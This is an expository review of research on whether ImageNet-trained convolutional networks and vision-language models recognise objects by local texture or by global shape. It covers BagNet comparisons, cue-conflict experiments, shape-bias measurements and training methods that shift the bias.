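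Removing the residual connections from a ResNet-50 greatly improved the results, and adding such connections to a VGG-like network ruined them. Both effects appeared in untrained networks with random weights. Smoothing the feature values largely solved the problem without changing the architecture. The failure on ResNets is therefore little evidence of how they recognise objects. VGG-19 is still used for such textures, for example in *Texture Representations in Deep Vision Models* (2026).

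### Whether the effects of masking add up

The additivity test works on all four networks. In BagNet, masking several well-separated squares at once lowers a logit by the sum of the drops from masking each one alone. This isn't true of a network that needs only one visible ear to recognize a cat. Masking either ear alone might lower its "cat" logit by 0.5, while masking both might lower it by 5.

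Brendel and Bethge divided each image into a grid of squares $q$ pixels wide and masked every second square in every second row, replacing it with its own average colour. The masked squares cover about a quarter of the image and are $q$ pixels apart. With 28-pixel squares, the grid is 8 × 8 and 16 squares are masked. They masked these squares one at a time and added up the separate drops, then masked them all together to get the joint drop. They calculated the Pearson correlation between the sum and the joint drop, and repeated the procedure for different values of $q$.

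A correlation can miss some departures from additivity. In this invented example, three networks have the same separate effects but different joint ones:

| Photograph | Sum of separate drops | Joint drop, network A | Joint drop, network B | Joint drop, network C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 12 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 18 | 8 |
| Correlation with the sum | | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

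Only network A is additive. Network B has a strong interaction, since applying the masks together triples every effect, yet its correlation is perfect. The test detects interactions that vary from image to image, as in network C.

VGG-16 showed little interaction between image parts more than about 30 pixels apart, which is close to the patch width of BagNet-33. The deeper and more accurate networks showed more, which is the paper's clearest evidence that they depart from BagNet. This does not show that they use global arrangement, since larger local features or unordered combinations could also produce interactions. Additivity also does not rule out the use of position, since a classifier could be perfectly additive and still give an ear twice as much weight in the top half of the image as in the bottom half.

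The masks themselves may also create interactions. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out 16-pixel squares in ImageNet photographs and found that ResNet-50 began to classify the pattern of squares. Its predictions shifted towards "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton", and were largely unrelated to the original content once a quarter of the image was masked. Brendel and Bethge also masked about a quarter of the image, but with average colours, which contrast less with their surroundings than black does. A regular grid of flat squares might still look like a crossword when a single square does not, so the joint effect of the masks could exceed the sum of their separate effects even in a network that never relates a cat's ears to its legs.

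Jain and colleagues avoided the problem in a vision transformer by leaving patches out of the input altogether. The transformer's prediction then mostly stayed the same or changed to a related class. This method does not work for ResNets because convolutional networks need a complete grid of pixels, but training ResNets on masked images reduced the problem.

### Masking the patches with the most evidence

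The remaining test measures whether BagNet and standard networks rely on the same parts of a photograph. Brendel and Bethge ranked squares of 8 × 8 pixels by BagNet's evidence, masked the top 100 (about an eighth of the image), and recorded the probability that a standard network still gave to its leading class. A lower probability means that the ranking picked out more important squares. For comparison, they also ranked the squares with four attribution methods, which estimate each pixel's importance from a network's own internal calculations. DeepLIFT performed best of the four.

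| Network tested | BagNet-9 ranking | BagNet-17 ranking | BagNet-33 ranking | DeepLIFT ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.158 | 0.151 | 0.193 | 0.162 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.281 | 0.263 | 0.291 | 0.379 |
| DenseNet-169 | 0.339 | 0.326 | 0.359 | 0.423 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.394 | 0.371 | 0.393 | 0.479 |

BagNet's rankings beat DeepLIFT's in every case except BagNet-33 on VGG-16, even though only DeepLIFT had access to the network under test. The places with strong local evidence matter to all four networks, but they may matter for different reasons. Covering a cat's ears removes evidence from a network that adds up local features, and also from one that checks whether the ears are above the eyes.

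The deeper networks kept more of their confidence, which Brendel and Bethge take as a sign that these networks use larger spatial relationships. It could equally mean that the networks use more local features, so that enough remain after the masking. The drop also depends on initial confidence, because a network that is more confident about the intact photograph has more confidence to lose.

Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025), in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, looked for the smallest set of pixels that preserves a network's label for an image. Their program ranks pixels by estimated contribution, then adds them to a blank image in that order until the original label returns. Across 1,000 ImageNet images, three Inception networks needed 23% to 25% of the pixels on average, and three versions of ResNet-152 needed 13% to 14%. The newer ConvNeXt-V2 and EVA models, which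 are larger and more accurate, needed 5% to 8%.

More accurate networks therefore do not always need more of the image. But the retained pixels keep their original positions, so even a small set can still show how parts are arranged. Kelly and colleagues point out that the size of the set also depends on how well a network handles a mostly blank image.

### Later tests of interactions and isolated patches

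Deng, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering and Explaining the Representation Bottleneck of DNNs*, measured interactions in a way that takes account of how much else is visible. They divided each image into 16 × 16 patches. For each pair of patches, they kept a set of other patches visible and recorded the network's score for the correct class in four conditions: with both patches of the pair added ($v_{12}$), with only the first ($v_1$), with only the second ($v_2$) and with neither ($v_0$). The interaction is

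$$(v_{12} - v_2) - (v_1 - v_0)$$

which is how much the second patch changes the effect of the first. If the score is additive, the result is zero whichever other patches are visible. They averaged over many sets of the same size, then took the absolute value and averaged over pairs of patches and images.

In AlexNet, VGG-16 and several ResNets, interactions between patches were strong when less than a tenth or more than nine tenths of the other patches were visible, and weak when about half were. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks*, found the same U-shaped pattern in GoogLeNet and five kinds of vision transformer. Strong interactions in a nearly complete image are hard to reconcile with a pure bag of features.

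However, these measurements can't confirm the trend from VGG-16 to deeper networks. The researchers divided each network's interaction strengths by that network's own average, so the curves show where interactions are strongest but not which network has more of them. They also pooled neighbouring and distant patches. Their score was $\log\frac{P}{1-P}$, where $P$ is the probability of the correct class. With 1,000 classes, this is not a linear function of the logits, so even BagNet could show some interaction. The dip in the middle may partly arise because positive and negative interactions in different contexts cancel out before the absolute value is taken.

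Deng and colleagues also tested the use of structure more directly in their 2025 study. They trained versions of VGG-16 on small images while suppressing either the interactions that need many visible patches or those that need few. They then compared accuracy under random masks with accuracy under masks that covered only the surroundings and left the centre whole. The versions without many-patch interactions did about equally well under both kinds of mask, while those without few-patch interactions did much better with an intact centre. Ordinary training gave a result in between, which they interpreted as partial use of global structure. An intact centre also preserves larger local features, so the difference can't be due to arrangement alone. Doshi and colleagues tested arrangement more directly in vision transformers by limiting the distance over which patches could exchange information.

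Other work also supports the importance of local evidence. In *CNNs Avoid Curse of Dimensionality by Learning on Patches*, Madala, Chandrasekaran and Bunk (2022) trained a standard ResNet-18 on isolated patches, each labelled with the class of the whole image. At test time they averaged the logits of all the patches in an image. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of images 32 pixels wide, this gave 66.7% accuracy with 4-pixel patches and 84.2% with 8-pixel patches, each of which covers a sixteenth of the image.

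BagNet is trained only on the average of its predictions over all patches, whereas Madala and colleagues trained a network to predict the image's label from each patch separately. They labelled even a patch of sky from a picture of an aeroplane "aeroplane", but averaging the patch predictions still gave the right answer most of the time. They also report that networks trained on whole images produce nearly identical heatmaps, and conclude that ordinary convolutional networks learn to label patches without being trained to. The heatmap comparison is qualitative, though, and even if the heatmaps highlight the same places, the ordinary networks could also be using how the pieces fit together.

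### "Better fine-tuning"

Brendel and Bethge conclude that deep networks improved on older bag-of-features methods mostly through "better fine-tuning", not a qualitatively different way of making decisions. The evidence for this is fairly good for VGG-16. Its top-5 accuracy is about 15 points higher than the older methods' 75%, and BagNet-33 achieves 12.6 of those points without access to the global arrangement of image parts. VGG-16 also shows little interaction between image parts separated by more than the width of BagNet-33's patches.

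The paper's own evidence supports the conclusion less well for deeper networks. ResNet-50's top-5 accuracy is only about 3 points higher than VGG-16's, but that gain removes nearly a third of the remaining errors. ResNet-50 also shows stronger interactions and less sensitivity to small masks. The discussion section is accordingly more cautious than the abstract, describing many networks as following a bag-of-features strategy "at least in part" and VGG-16 as particularly close to one.

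"Fine-tuning" also understates how much the processing within patches changed. Csurka's system described patches using a fixed procedure, whereas BagNet applies a trained deep network to each one, which can combine edges into contours and contours into an eye or a beak. Although BagNet adds up evidence in an old way, it recognises what is in a patch through a process much closer to the layered one that LeCun, Bengio and Hinton described.

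## The cue-conflict experiment and the finding of texture bias

Cue-conflict images combine the shape of one class with the texture of another, which separates the two cues. Comparisons between BagNet and standard networks don't show which local features matter most, because a small patch can contain texture such as fur, part of a shape such as the tip of an ear, or both. When researchers began testing networks with cue-conflict images, the common view was that networks recognise objects by shape.

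### The earlier view

In a review of neural networks as models of biological vision, Kriegeskorte (2015) wrote that a network "acquires complex knowledge about the kinds of shapes associated with each category". He used "shape" broadly to mean any feature, simple or complex, defined by brightness or colour, so his claim could cover a tabby's stripes as well as its outline.

Experiments also seemed to support the narrower meaning. In *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity*, Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck (2016) tested three networks on drawings of 61 everyday objects. The networks correctly classified 80% to 90% of the colour drawings. Accuracy fell by about 15 percentage points without colour and by another 30 for black silhouettes, but stayed far above chance.

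Ritter, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks*, borrowed a test from child psychology. Children tend to apply a new word to other things of the same shape, which psychologists call a shape bias. Ritter and colleagues compared an Inception network's features for an object with its features for two others, one similar in shape and the other in colour. The object with the similar shape was the closer match 68% of the time in psychologists' own photographs and 97% of the time in pictures from the web. However, they tested shape against colour, not texture.

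### Silhouettes, figurines and scrambled parts

Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, ran five experiments that cast doubt on this view. In the first, they filled 40 object silhouettes with the surface texture of a different object, producing images such as a teapot with the dimples of a golf ball and a camel with zebra stripes. VGG-19's first guess matched the shape for five images, the texture for four and neither for the rest. It gave the texture's label a higher probability than the shape's for 23 images and a lower one for 17.

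Despite this near-tie overall, shape won for 14 of the 20 man-made objects but only 3 of the 20 animals. Baker and colleagues suggest that training may teach a network to give texture less weight for things like sofas, which come in many fabrics, than for leopards, whose fur hardly varies. Animals also change their outline as they move.

The next three experiments removed the usual texture. VGG-19 had the right label among its first five guesses for only 2 of 20 glass figurines and 2 of 40 outline drawings, though people recognise all of them easily. For black silhouettes, it had the right label for 20 of 40. The network may have detected shape in the figurines and outline drawings too, but given more weight to their misleading surfaces. "Envelope" was among the first five guesses for 19 of the 40 outline drawings, which consist of thin black lines on white. Changing the silhouettes' colours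 lowered the score to 7 for white shapes on black and 9 for red shapes on white, and the guesses for a red cannon included "fire engine".

The last experiment tested local shape against global arrangement. Baker and colleagues took six silhouettes that VGG-19 had recognised and altered each in two ways. The first rearranged the parts but kept most of the local contours. VGG-19's top five labels still included the correct one for five of the six, whereas people named only 23% of these silhouettes after a one-second look and 37% with unlimited time. The second kept the overall form but made the outline saw-toothed. VGG-19 got none of these right, while people named 92% after one second.

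Baker and colleagues conclude that the networks use local features of contours and have no access to global shape. The rearranged silhouettes are good evidence that VGG-19 can recognize an object without the correct arrangement of its parts, though there were only six and the probability of the right label fell by more than half on average. The saw-toothed silhouettes are harder to interpret because the teeth add features as well as removing them. VGG-19 often guessed poodles and curly-coated retrievers, so it may have responded to the teeth as if they were curly fur. A network that represented global shape but gave more weight to fur could make the same mistake.

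### Making a cat with elephant skin

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018) created a larger set of cue-conflict images and showed them to both networks and people. They used 16 categories: five animals (cat, dog, bear, elephant and bird), five vehicles (car, truck, bicycle, boat and airplane) and six household objects (chair, clock, bottle, knife, oven and keyboard). The shapes came from 160 photographs of single objects on a white background, ten per category, and the textures from 48 pictures, three per category.

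The texture pictures for animals show skin or fur that fills the frame. Many man-made objects have no distinctive surface, so the texture for "bottle" is a picture of many bottles side by side. "Texture" in this experiment can therefore include some local shape, such as the neck of a bottle. Geirhos and colleagues replaced every source picture that any of their four networks misclassified, so all four could recognise every shape and texture before the two were combined.

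They combined them with style transfer, which extends the texture synthesis of Gatys and colleagues. Texture synthesis matches only Gram matrices, which ignore position, and style transfer adds a second target that depends on it. To put elephant skin on a cat, the algorithm passes both photographs through a VGG network. It stores the cat's feature values $F^{\text{cat}}$ at every position in a deep layer, and the elephant skin's Gram matrices $G^{l,\text{skin}}$ in several layers. It then adjusts the pixels of a third image to reduce

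$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha \sum_{i,k}\big(F_{ik} - F^{\text{cat}}_{ik}\big)^2 + \beta \sum_l w_l \sum_{i,j}\big(G^l_{ij} - G^{l,\text{skin}}_{ij}\big)^2$$

where $i$ and $j$ number the feature maps, $k$ the positions and $l$ the layers, and $w_l$ is the weight of each layer. The first term keeps the cat's ears, eyes and outline where they were. The second gives the image grey, wrinkled skin. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the balance between the two.

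ResNet-50 gave the picture of elephant skin an 81.4% probability of being an Indian elephant, and the photograph of the cat a 71.1% probability of being a tabby. For the combined image, its top predictions were Indian elephant (63.9%), indri (a kind of lemur, 26.4%) and black swan (9.6%). These total 99.9%, leaving almost no probability for ImageNet's five classes of domestic cat.

Geirhos and colleagues made five images for each of the 16 × 16 pairings of shape and texture categories, or 1,280 in all. They excluded from the analysis the 80 images whose shape and texture belong to the same category, leaving 1,200 in which the two conflict.

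### The shape-bias score

An answer to a cue-conflict image can match the shape, the texture or neither. If $n_s$ answers match the shape and $n_t$ match the texture, then

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_s}{n_s + n_t}$$

Texture bias is the remainder, $n_t/(n_s+n_t)$. According to Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, this test is still the most widely used way to measure the preference. Here is an invented set of answers:

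| Shape | Texture | Network's answer | Matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | Elephant | Elephant | Texture |
| Car | Clock | Clock | Texture |
| Bear | Bottle | Bottle | Texture |
| Bicycle | Cat | Cat | Texture |
| Chair | Dog | Chair | Shape |
| Boat | Bird | Knife | Neither |
| Dog | Oven | Truck | Neither |
| Knife | Bear | Bird | Neither |

One answer matches the shape and four match the texture, so the shape bias is 1/5, or 20%. This calculation excludes the other three answers, so it doesn't reflect that the network named the shape in only one of the eight images.

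### People and networks on the same images

In each trial, a person saw an image for 200 milliseconds and then visual noise for another 200. The noise was meant to limit further processing in the brain, because the networks process an image in a single pass. The person then had 1.5 seconds to click one of 16 category icons. The instructions favoured neither cue and told people there was no right or wrong answer. For the networks, Geirhos and colleagues mapped the 1,000 ImageNet classes to the same 16 categories, so that "tabby" counted as "cat".

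The study comprised nine experiments, with 97 people and 48,560 trials. Five used images without conflicting cues. People and networks recognised nearly all the original objects, greyscale versions, and texture pictures. The networks did much worse than people on silhouettes, and worse still on drawings that showed only edges. But these silhouettes and drawings look very unlike the photographs the networks had learned from, so unfamiliarity could explain the failures. Geirhos and colleagues treated cue-conflict images as the decisive test because those images look more natural.

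Ten people judged all 1,280 cue-conflict images, which took each of them 47 minutes. The percentages below cover only the answers that matched one of the two cues:

| Observer | Shape | Texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet (InceptionV1) | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

All four networks preferred texture. The bias was strongest in VGG-16, the network that behaved most like BagNet in Brendel and Bethge's tests, while AlexNet came fairly close to an even split. Small differences between networks may mean little, because Ritter and colleagues had found that the preference for shape over colour varied greatly among copies of the same network that differed only in their random starting weights.

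Several control experiments support the contrast with people. When Geirhos and colleagues told ten other people to ignore the texture, their answers hardly differed from the first group's. Another ten, told to ignore the shape, still showed a substantial shape bias. Texture bias also appeared in ResNet-152, DenseNet-121 and the very compact SqueezeNet, and in a ResNet-101 trained on Open Images instead of ImageNet.

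In a control experiment, Geirhos and colleagues filled silhouettes with textures, much as Baker and colleagues had done, and showed them to 32 people. People still preferred shape, but the networks' texture bias was less pronounced than with style transfer. This fits the 23-to-17 split that Baker and colleagues found for VGG-19. The size of the bias therefore depends on how the experimenter constructs the conflict. Geirhos and colleagues trust style transfer more because they think it separates shape from texture more cleanly.

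### Stylized-ImageNet

Geirhos and colleagues suspected that the bias came from the training data. BagNet had classified most of ImageNet using only local features, so a network trained on it might have little need to learn anything else. To test this, they built Stylized-ImageNet by giving every ImageNet photograph the style of a painting picked at random from a collection of 79,434. One tabby might have thick blue brushstrokes and the next fine grey hatching. The painting is unrelated to the class, so the new texture does not help predict the label, but most of the large contours remain.

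The style transfer used for the test images would have been too slow for more than a million photographs, so they used a faster method called AdaIN (adaptive instance normalisation). It takes each feature map of the photograph and gives it the mean and the spread of the same map for the painting:

$$\text{AdaIN}(x, y) = \sigma(y)\,\frac{x - \mu(x)}{\sigma(x)} + \mu(y)$$

Here $x$ is the photograph's values in one map, $y$ is the painting's, $\mu$ is the mean and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. Suppose a map has the values 0 and 4 at two positions in the photograph, so that its mean is 2 and its standard deviation is 2. If the painting's map has mean 10 and standard deviation 1, the values become 9 and 11. The second position still has the higher value, so the layout is preserved, but the mean and standard deviation now match the painting's. A second network then turns the adjusted maps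 back into an image. Using different methods to make the training and test images also made it less likely that a network would score well on the cue-conflict test just by learning the artifacts of one algorithm.

Geirhos and colleagues trained ResNet-50 and the three BagNets on Stylized-ImageNet and measured top-5 accuracy:

| Network | Trained and tested on ImageNet | Trained on ImageNet, tested on Stylized | Trained and tested on Stylized | Trained on Stylized, tested on ImageNet |
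|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.9% | 16.4% | 79.0% | 82.6% |
| BagNet-33 | 86.4% | 4.2% | 48.9% | 53.0% |
| BagNet-17 | 80.3% | 2.5% | 29.3% | 32.6% |
| BagNet-9 | 70.0% | 1.4% | 10.0% | 10.9% |

An ordinary ResNet-50 has an accuracy of only 16.4% on the stylised images, but training on them raises this to 79.0%. The network trained this way also classifies ordinary photographs with 82.6% accuracy, which Geirhos and colleagues take as a sign that shape-based features carry over to natural images. However, they started from weights already trained on ImageNet, so part of the accuracy on photographs may come from that earlier training.

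The BagNets' accuracy on Stylized-ImageNet shows whether small patches are still enough to classify an image. BagNet-33 is only 6.5 points behind ResNet-50 on ordinary ImageNet but 30 points behind on Stylized-ImageNet, even after training on it. For BagNet-9, the gap grows from 23 points to 69. If stylised patches still contained most of the information needed for the label, the BagNets should have learned to use it, as they do on ordinary photographs. ResNet-50's extra accuracy on stylised images must therefore come largely from information that 33×33-pixel patches don't provide.

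Geirhos and colleagues conclude that the stylised images force a network to integrate information over long distances, but the BagNet result doesn't fully support this. A network might also benefit from using contours 60 or 80 pixels long, or from detecting an ear and a paw anywhere in the same picture, without using the arrangement of the whole animal. Some useful local features also survived stylisation. BagNet-33 still had the right label among its top five predictions for nearly half the stylised images, probably because many ear tips and wheel rims remain recognisable.

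### Shape bias, accuracy and robustness after training

Training on Stylized-ImageNet raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 22% to 81%. AlexNet and VGG-16 changed similarly. Some of the increase could come from learning to ignore transferred styles, since both the training and test images were made with style transfer. But the retrained ResNet-50 also chose shape more often than the ordinary one on the filled silhouettes, which involve no style transfer.

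The effects on other tasks depended on whether the training included ordinary photographs as well:

| Training of ResNet-50 | Top-1, ImageNet | Object detection | Corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.1% | 70.7 | 76.7 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 60.2% | 70.6 | 77.3 |
| Both | 74.6% | 74.0 | 69.3 |
| Both, then ImageNet again | 76.7% | 75.1 | 73.8 |

The detection score measures how well a system built on the network finds objects in the Pascal VOC photographs and draws boxes around them. Corruption error, where lower is better, is measured on ImageNet-C, a benchmark of 15 kinds of image damage such as noise, blur, fog and compression.

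Training on stylised images alone lowered top-1 accuracy by 16 points. Training on both stylised images and ImageNet, then on ImageNet again, raised accuracy by 0.6 points over ordinary training and clearly improved object detection. Geirhos and colleagues attribute these gains to a stronger representation of shape. This makes sense for detection, because the boxes follow the outlines of objects. The accuracy gain is weaker evidence, since that network also went through many more rounds of training.

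The results for damaged images are also mixed. In one set of tests with noise, reduced contrast and other distortions, the network trained only on stylised images did better than the ordinary one on almost everything except blur, and was nearly as accurate as people. On ImageNet-C, however, its overall error was slightly higher than the ordinary network's. It was more accurate on images with noise but less accurate on those with changes in brightness, JPEG compression and most kinds of blur. Training on stylised and ordinary images together gave the lowest error. A strong shape bias was therefore not enough to make a network robust to every kind of distortion, and some of the improvement may come from the greater variety of training images.

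### Which cue wins, and which cues a network uses

The cue-conflict experiment measures whether a network classifies an image by its shape or its texture when the two conflict. Many readers took it to show that convolutional networks use only texture, which is a stronger claim. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) says the idea that these networks are inherently texture-biased "has shaped much of the discourse" about the features they use.

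A network can choose the texture category for every cue-conflict image and still depend on shape. For example, if the shape of a cat adds 2 to the logit for "cat" and elephant skin adds 3 to the logit for "elephant", the network will classify every cat with elephant skin as an elephant, and its shape bias on these images will be 0%. But if a cat's fur also adds 3 to the logit for "cat", shape supplies two fifths of the evidence in an ordinary photograph of a cat, where the two cues agree. Shape bias measures which cue prevails when they conflict, not how much accuracy the network would lose if either were removed.

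The networks' answers also rule out the idea that they use only texture. Kim and colleagues found that convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, when limited to the benchmark's categories, named the texture in an average of 30% of the cue-conflict images and the shape in 20%. If the networks used only texture, they would match the shape only by chance, which would happen in fewer than 5% of the images if the other 70% of their answers were spread evenly over the 15 remaining categories.

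The earlier findings are therefore compatible with texture bias. Kubilius and colleagues found, and Baker and colleagues confirmed, that networks can often identify an object from its black silhouette. This is because a silhouette has no texture that conflicts with its outline. Networks can also prefer texture to shape even if they prefer shape to colour.

Later summaries sometimes made the evidence sound more clear-cut than it was. In *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks* (2023), Baker's group recalled that when texture and shape conflicted, "the networks classified based on texture". In the original experiment, VGG-19's first guess matched the texture in 4 of 40 images and the shape in 5.

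Geirhos and colleagues hypothesized that convolutional networks trained in the usual way rely more on texture than on global shape. They then showed that the same ResNet-50 architecture could learn to rely more on shape when trained on Stylized-ImageNet, and concluded that the bias comes from the training data rather than the network's design. Researchers still dispute this conclusion. Kayyam (2026) argues that texture bias is rooted in the architecture of purely feed-forward convolutional networks, and that more data or altered training images will not remove it.

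## How training changes shape bias

Texture bias could come from convolution itself, from ImageNet's photographs and labels, or from how researchers train networks on them. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) examined all three possibilities in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*. They first trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on images with conflicting shapes and textures, using either the shapes or the textures as labels.

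The clearest results came from Navon figures, which are large letters built from small copies of another letter, such as an H made of little Ts. Both the "shape" and the "texture" are letters, so neither task is harder in principle. Both networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones, and AlexNet needed fewer examples and less training to do it. BagNet-17 learned the small letters better than the large ones. Convolution therefore doesn't prevent a network from learning shape, so Hermann and colleagues looked for the cause of texture bias in ImageNet training.

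### Cropping, blur and colour

In standard training, a program cuts a random rectangle out of each photograph, covering anywhere from 8% to 100% of its area, and resizes it to 224 by 224 pixels. A small crop of a cat may contain nothing but fur, yet its label is still "tabby". Hermann and colleagues compared this method with always using the centre of the photograph:

| Network | Shape bias, random crops | Shape bias, centre crops | Top-1, random crops | Top-1, centre crops |
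|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 28.2% | 37.5% | 56.4% | 50.7% |
| VGG-16 | 11.2% | 15.8% | 71.8% | 62.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 19.5% | 28.4% | 76.6% | 70.7% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 23.1% | 27.9% | 80.3% | 77.3% |

Random cropping makes all four networks more accurate and more texture-biased.

They also altered the appearance of half the training images. Random noise raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5% to 30.7%, colour distortion to 25.8% and blur to 25.2%. Rotating images by 90, 180 or 270 degrees had no effect. In the next table, each row adds one change to those above it. The sketches are human drawings of the ImageNet classes.

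| Training of ResNet-50 | Named the shape | Named the texture | Shape bias | Top-1, ImageNet | Top-1, sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 11.7% | 48.4% | 19.5% | 76.6% | 22.4% |
| + colour distortion | 15.3% | 44.2% | 25.8% | 76.9% | 28.1% |
| + blur | 17.2% | 38.8% | 30.7% | 76.8% | 29.0% |
| + noise | 20.1% | 35.5% | 36.1% | 75.9% | 29.8% |
| + crops of at least 64% | 29.1% | 30.7% | 48.7% | 73.5% | 30.9% |
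| + changes applied more often | 33.3% | 27.1% | 55.2% | 72.0% | 30.4% |
| + three times the training | 38.3% | 23.3% | 62.2% | 71.1% | 30.5% |

The final network classifies images more often by shape than by texture, without any training on stylised images. The share of answers that match either cue rises only from 60.1% to 61.6%, so shape answers have largely replaced texture answers. Most of the improvement on sketches comes from colour distortion alone. The later changes more than double shape bias but raise accuracy on sketches by only 2.4 points.

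### Training objective and architecture

Hermann and colleagues suspected that ImageNet's labels, with their many dog breeds, might encourage texture bias, so they tested networks that had learned their features without labels. They froze each network's convolutional layers and trained a new classifier on top with the ImageNet labels.

One of these networks was trained to predict how far a photograph had been rotated. The ResNet-50 version had a shape bias of 32.3%, compared with 21.9% for a ResNet-50 trained on labels. It named the shape only slightly more often (14.2% of images, up from 13.5%) but named the texture much less often (29.8%, down from 48.2%). Most of the increase in shape bias therefore reflects worse recognition of textures.

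Another method, SimCLR, trains a network to produce similar features for two altered versions of the same photograph. Its shape bias was 37.0%, but a network trained with labels and the same alterations (crops, colour distortion and blur) reached 40.4%. The alterations seem to affect shape bias more than the absence of labels does.

Architecture affected shape bias less. Replacing ResNet-50's convolutions with attention over small neighbourhoods left shape bias about the same, at 20.2% compared with 23.2% for the original network. Three networks designed to resemble the primate visual system scored 14.9%, 20.3% and 36.7%. The highest-scoring one has recurrent connections, which feed a layer's output back into it. Among 16 high-performing architectures trained with the same settings, the more accurate ones had a higher shape bias, the opposite of the trade-off in the table above.

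Kayyam argues that altering training images will not remove texture bias from feed-forward convolutional networks. This is hard to reconcile with these results, at least when the bias is measured by the cue-conflict test. Training on altered images raised the shape bias of ResNet-50, a feed-forward convolutional network, from 19.5% to 62.2%.

### Shape information in the hidden layers

A network that classifies an image by its texture may still contain information about the shape. To check, Hermann and colleagues froze networks trained on ImageNet and trained a linear classifier to predict the shape or the texture of cue-conflict images from the values in one layer. Guessing would be right 6.25% of the time. The classifier identified 77.9% of shapes and 65.6% of textures from AlexNet's last convolutional layer, and 66.2% of shapes and 80.9% of textures from ResNet-50's.

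Accuracy for shape dropped in AlexNet's later layers and after ResNet-50's final pooling. Pooling discards the positions of features, which may explain part of the drop, but it also gives the classifier far fewer values. The test doesn't show whether these layers represent global arrangement or only local shape.

Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021), in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, report another sign that standard training produces shape features but gives them little weight. They took a ResNet-18 trained on photographs of 20 ImageNet classes and retrained it on stylised images, changing only the numbers that rescale and shift each feature map and leaving the filters fixed. The network classified 63 of 400 cue-conflict images by shape before retraining and 130 afterwards.

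### Vision-language models and prompts

A vision-language model joins an image encoder to a language model so that it can answer questions about pictures. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) gave many such models the original cue-conflict images and asked which of the 16 categories best described each one. Shape bias ranged from 52.9% to 73.8%, between the scores of ResNet-50 (22%) and people (96%). Among models that could also write captions, it averaged 61.6% when they answered the question and 63.9% when they captioned the images.

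Much of the difference from ResNet-50 is already present in the image encoder. Many of the models use CLIP ViT-L/14, a vision transformer trained to match images with their captions, which has a shape bias of about 60% by itself. Gavrikov and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Geirhos's group, which found that this kind of training increases shape bias in vision transformers but not in convolutional networks. CLIP and ResNet-50 differ in architecture, training data and objective, so comparing their scores can't separate the effects of these three factors.

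Adding the language model also changed shape bias, by between −9.5 and +7.4 points relative to the encoder alone. The wording of the question affected shape bias too. Gavrikov and colleagues used a second language model to search for prompts that favoured shape or texture, and moved the shape bias of InternVL-Chat 1.1 between 49% and 72% with little change in accuracy. They tuned the prompts on the test images, so this range might not carry over to new images. In the original study, telling people to ignore shape similarly lowered their shape bias to about 70%.

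Newer models still respond unevenly to prompts. In *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting*, Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues (2026) tested models such as Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 on seven other cue conflicts. The conflict most similar to shape versus texture uses hybrid images, which combine the coarse structure of one object with the fine detail of another. People named the coarse object 79.5% of the time, compared with at most 61.0% for any model.

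On hybrid images, the best prompts increased how often Qwen3.5-9B chose the coarse object only from 55.8% to 63.1%, although a prompt asking for the left or right half of a picture worked almost perfectly. Training 32 extra input vectors for the image encoder, with the model's own weights frozen, raised the rate to 99.3%. A separate set of vectors made the model choose the fine detail 87.4% of the time. The model can therefore use either cue, even when prompts have little effect on which one it chooses.

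### A developmental visual diet

Newborns see a blurred, low-contrast world with little colour. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) tested whether a similar start would help networks. They combined measurements of human sight from birth to age 25 into a "developmental visual diet", a schedule that alters the training images to match sight at a simulated age.

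The first step is blur. For an image $w$ pixels wide and an acuity of $x$, where normal adult sight is 1, the width of the blur is

$$\sigma = \frac{4\,(20/600)\,w}{100\,x}$$

An acuity of 20/600 means seeing at 20 feet what a typical adult sees at 600. For an image 224 pixels wide, $\sigma$ is about 9 pixels at this acuity and 0.3 pixels at normal adult acuity.

The second step reduces contrast information. A Fourier transform breaks the image into waves of different widths, and the program deletes every wave whose power falls below the threshold

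$$T_t = \frac{P_{\max}\,\beta\,(1-C_t)}{\max(t/\lambda,\,1)}$$

Here $t$ is the age in months, $P_{\max}$ is the power of the strongest wave, $C_t$ is contrast sensitivity on a scale from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ and $\lambda$ are constants. The threshold falls as $t$ and $C_t$ increase, so fainter waves remain in the image. The last step mixes the colour image with a greyscale copy, and the share of colour grows with age.

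Training lasted 300 epochs, or passes through the training data. The version with the strongest effect on shape bias added one month per epoch, so the network reached age 25 at the end of training. A balanced version added two months per epoch, and a version tuned for accuracy added four. The test images were always sharp and in full colour.

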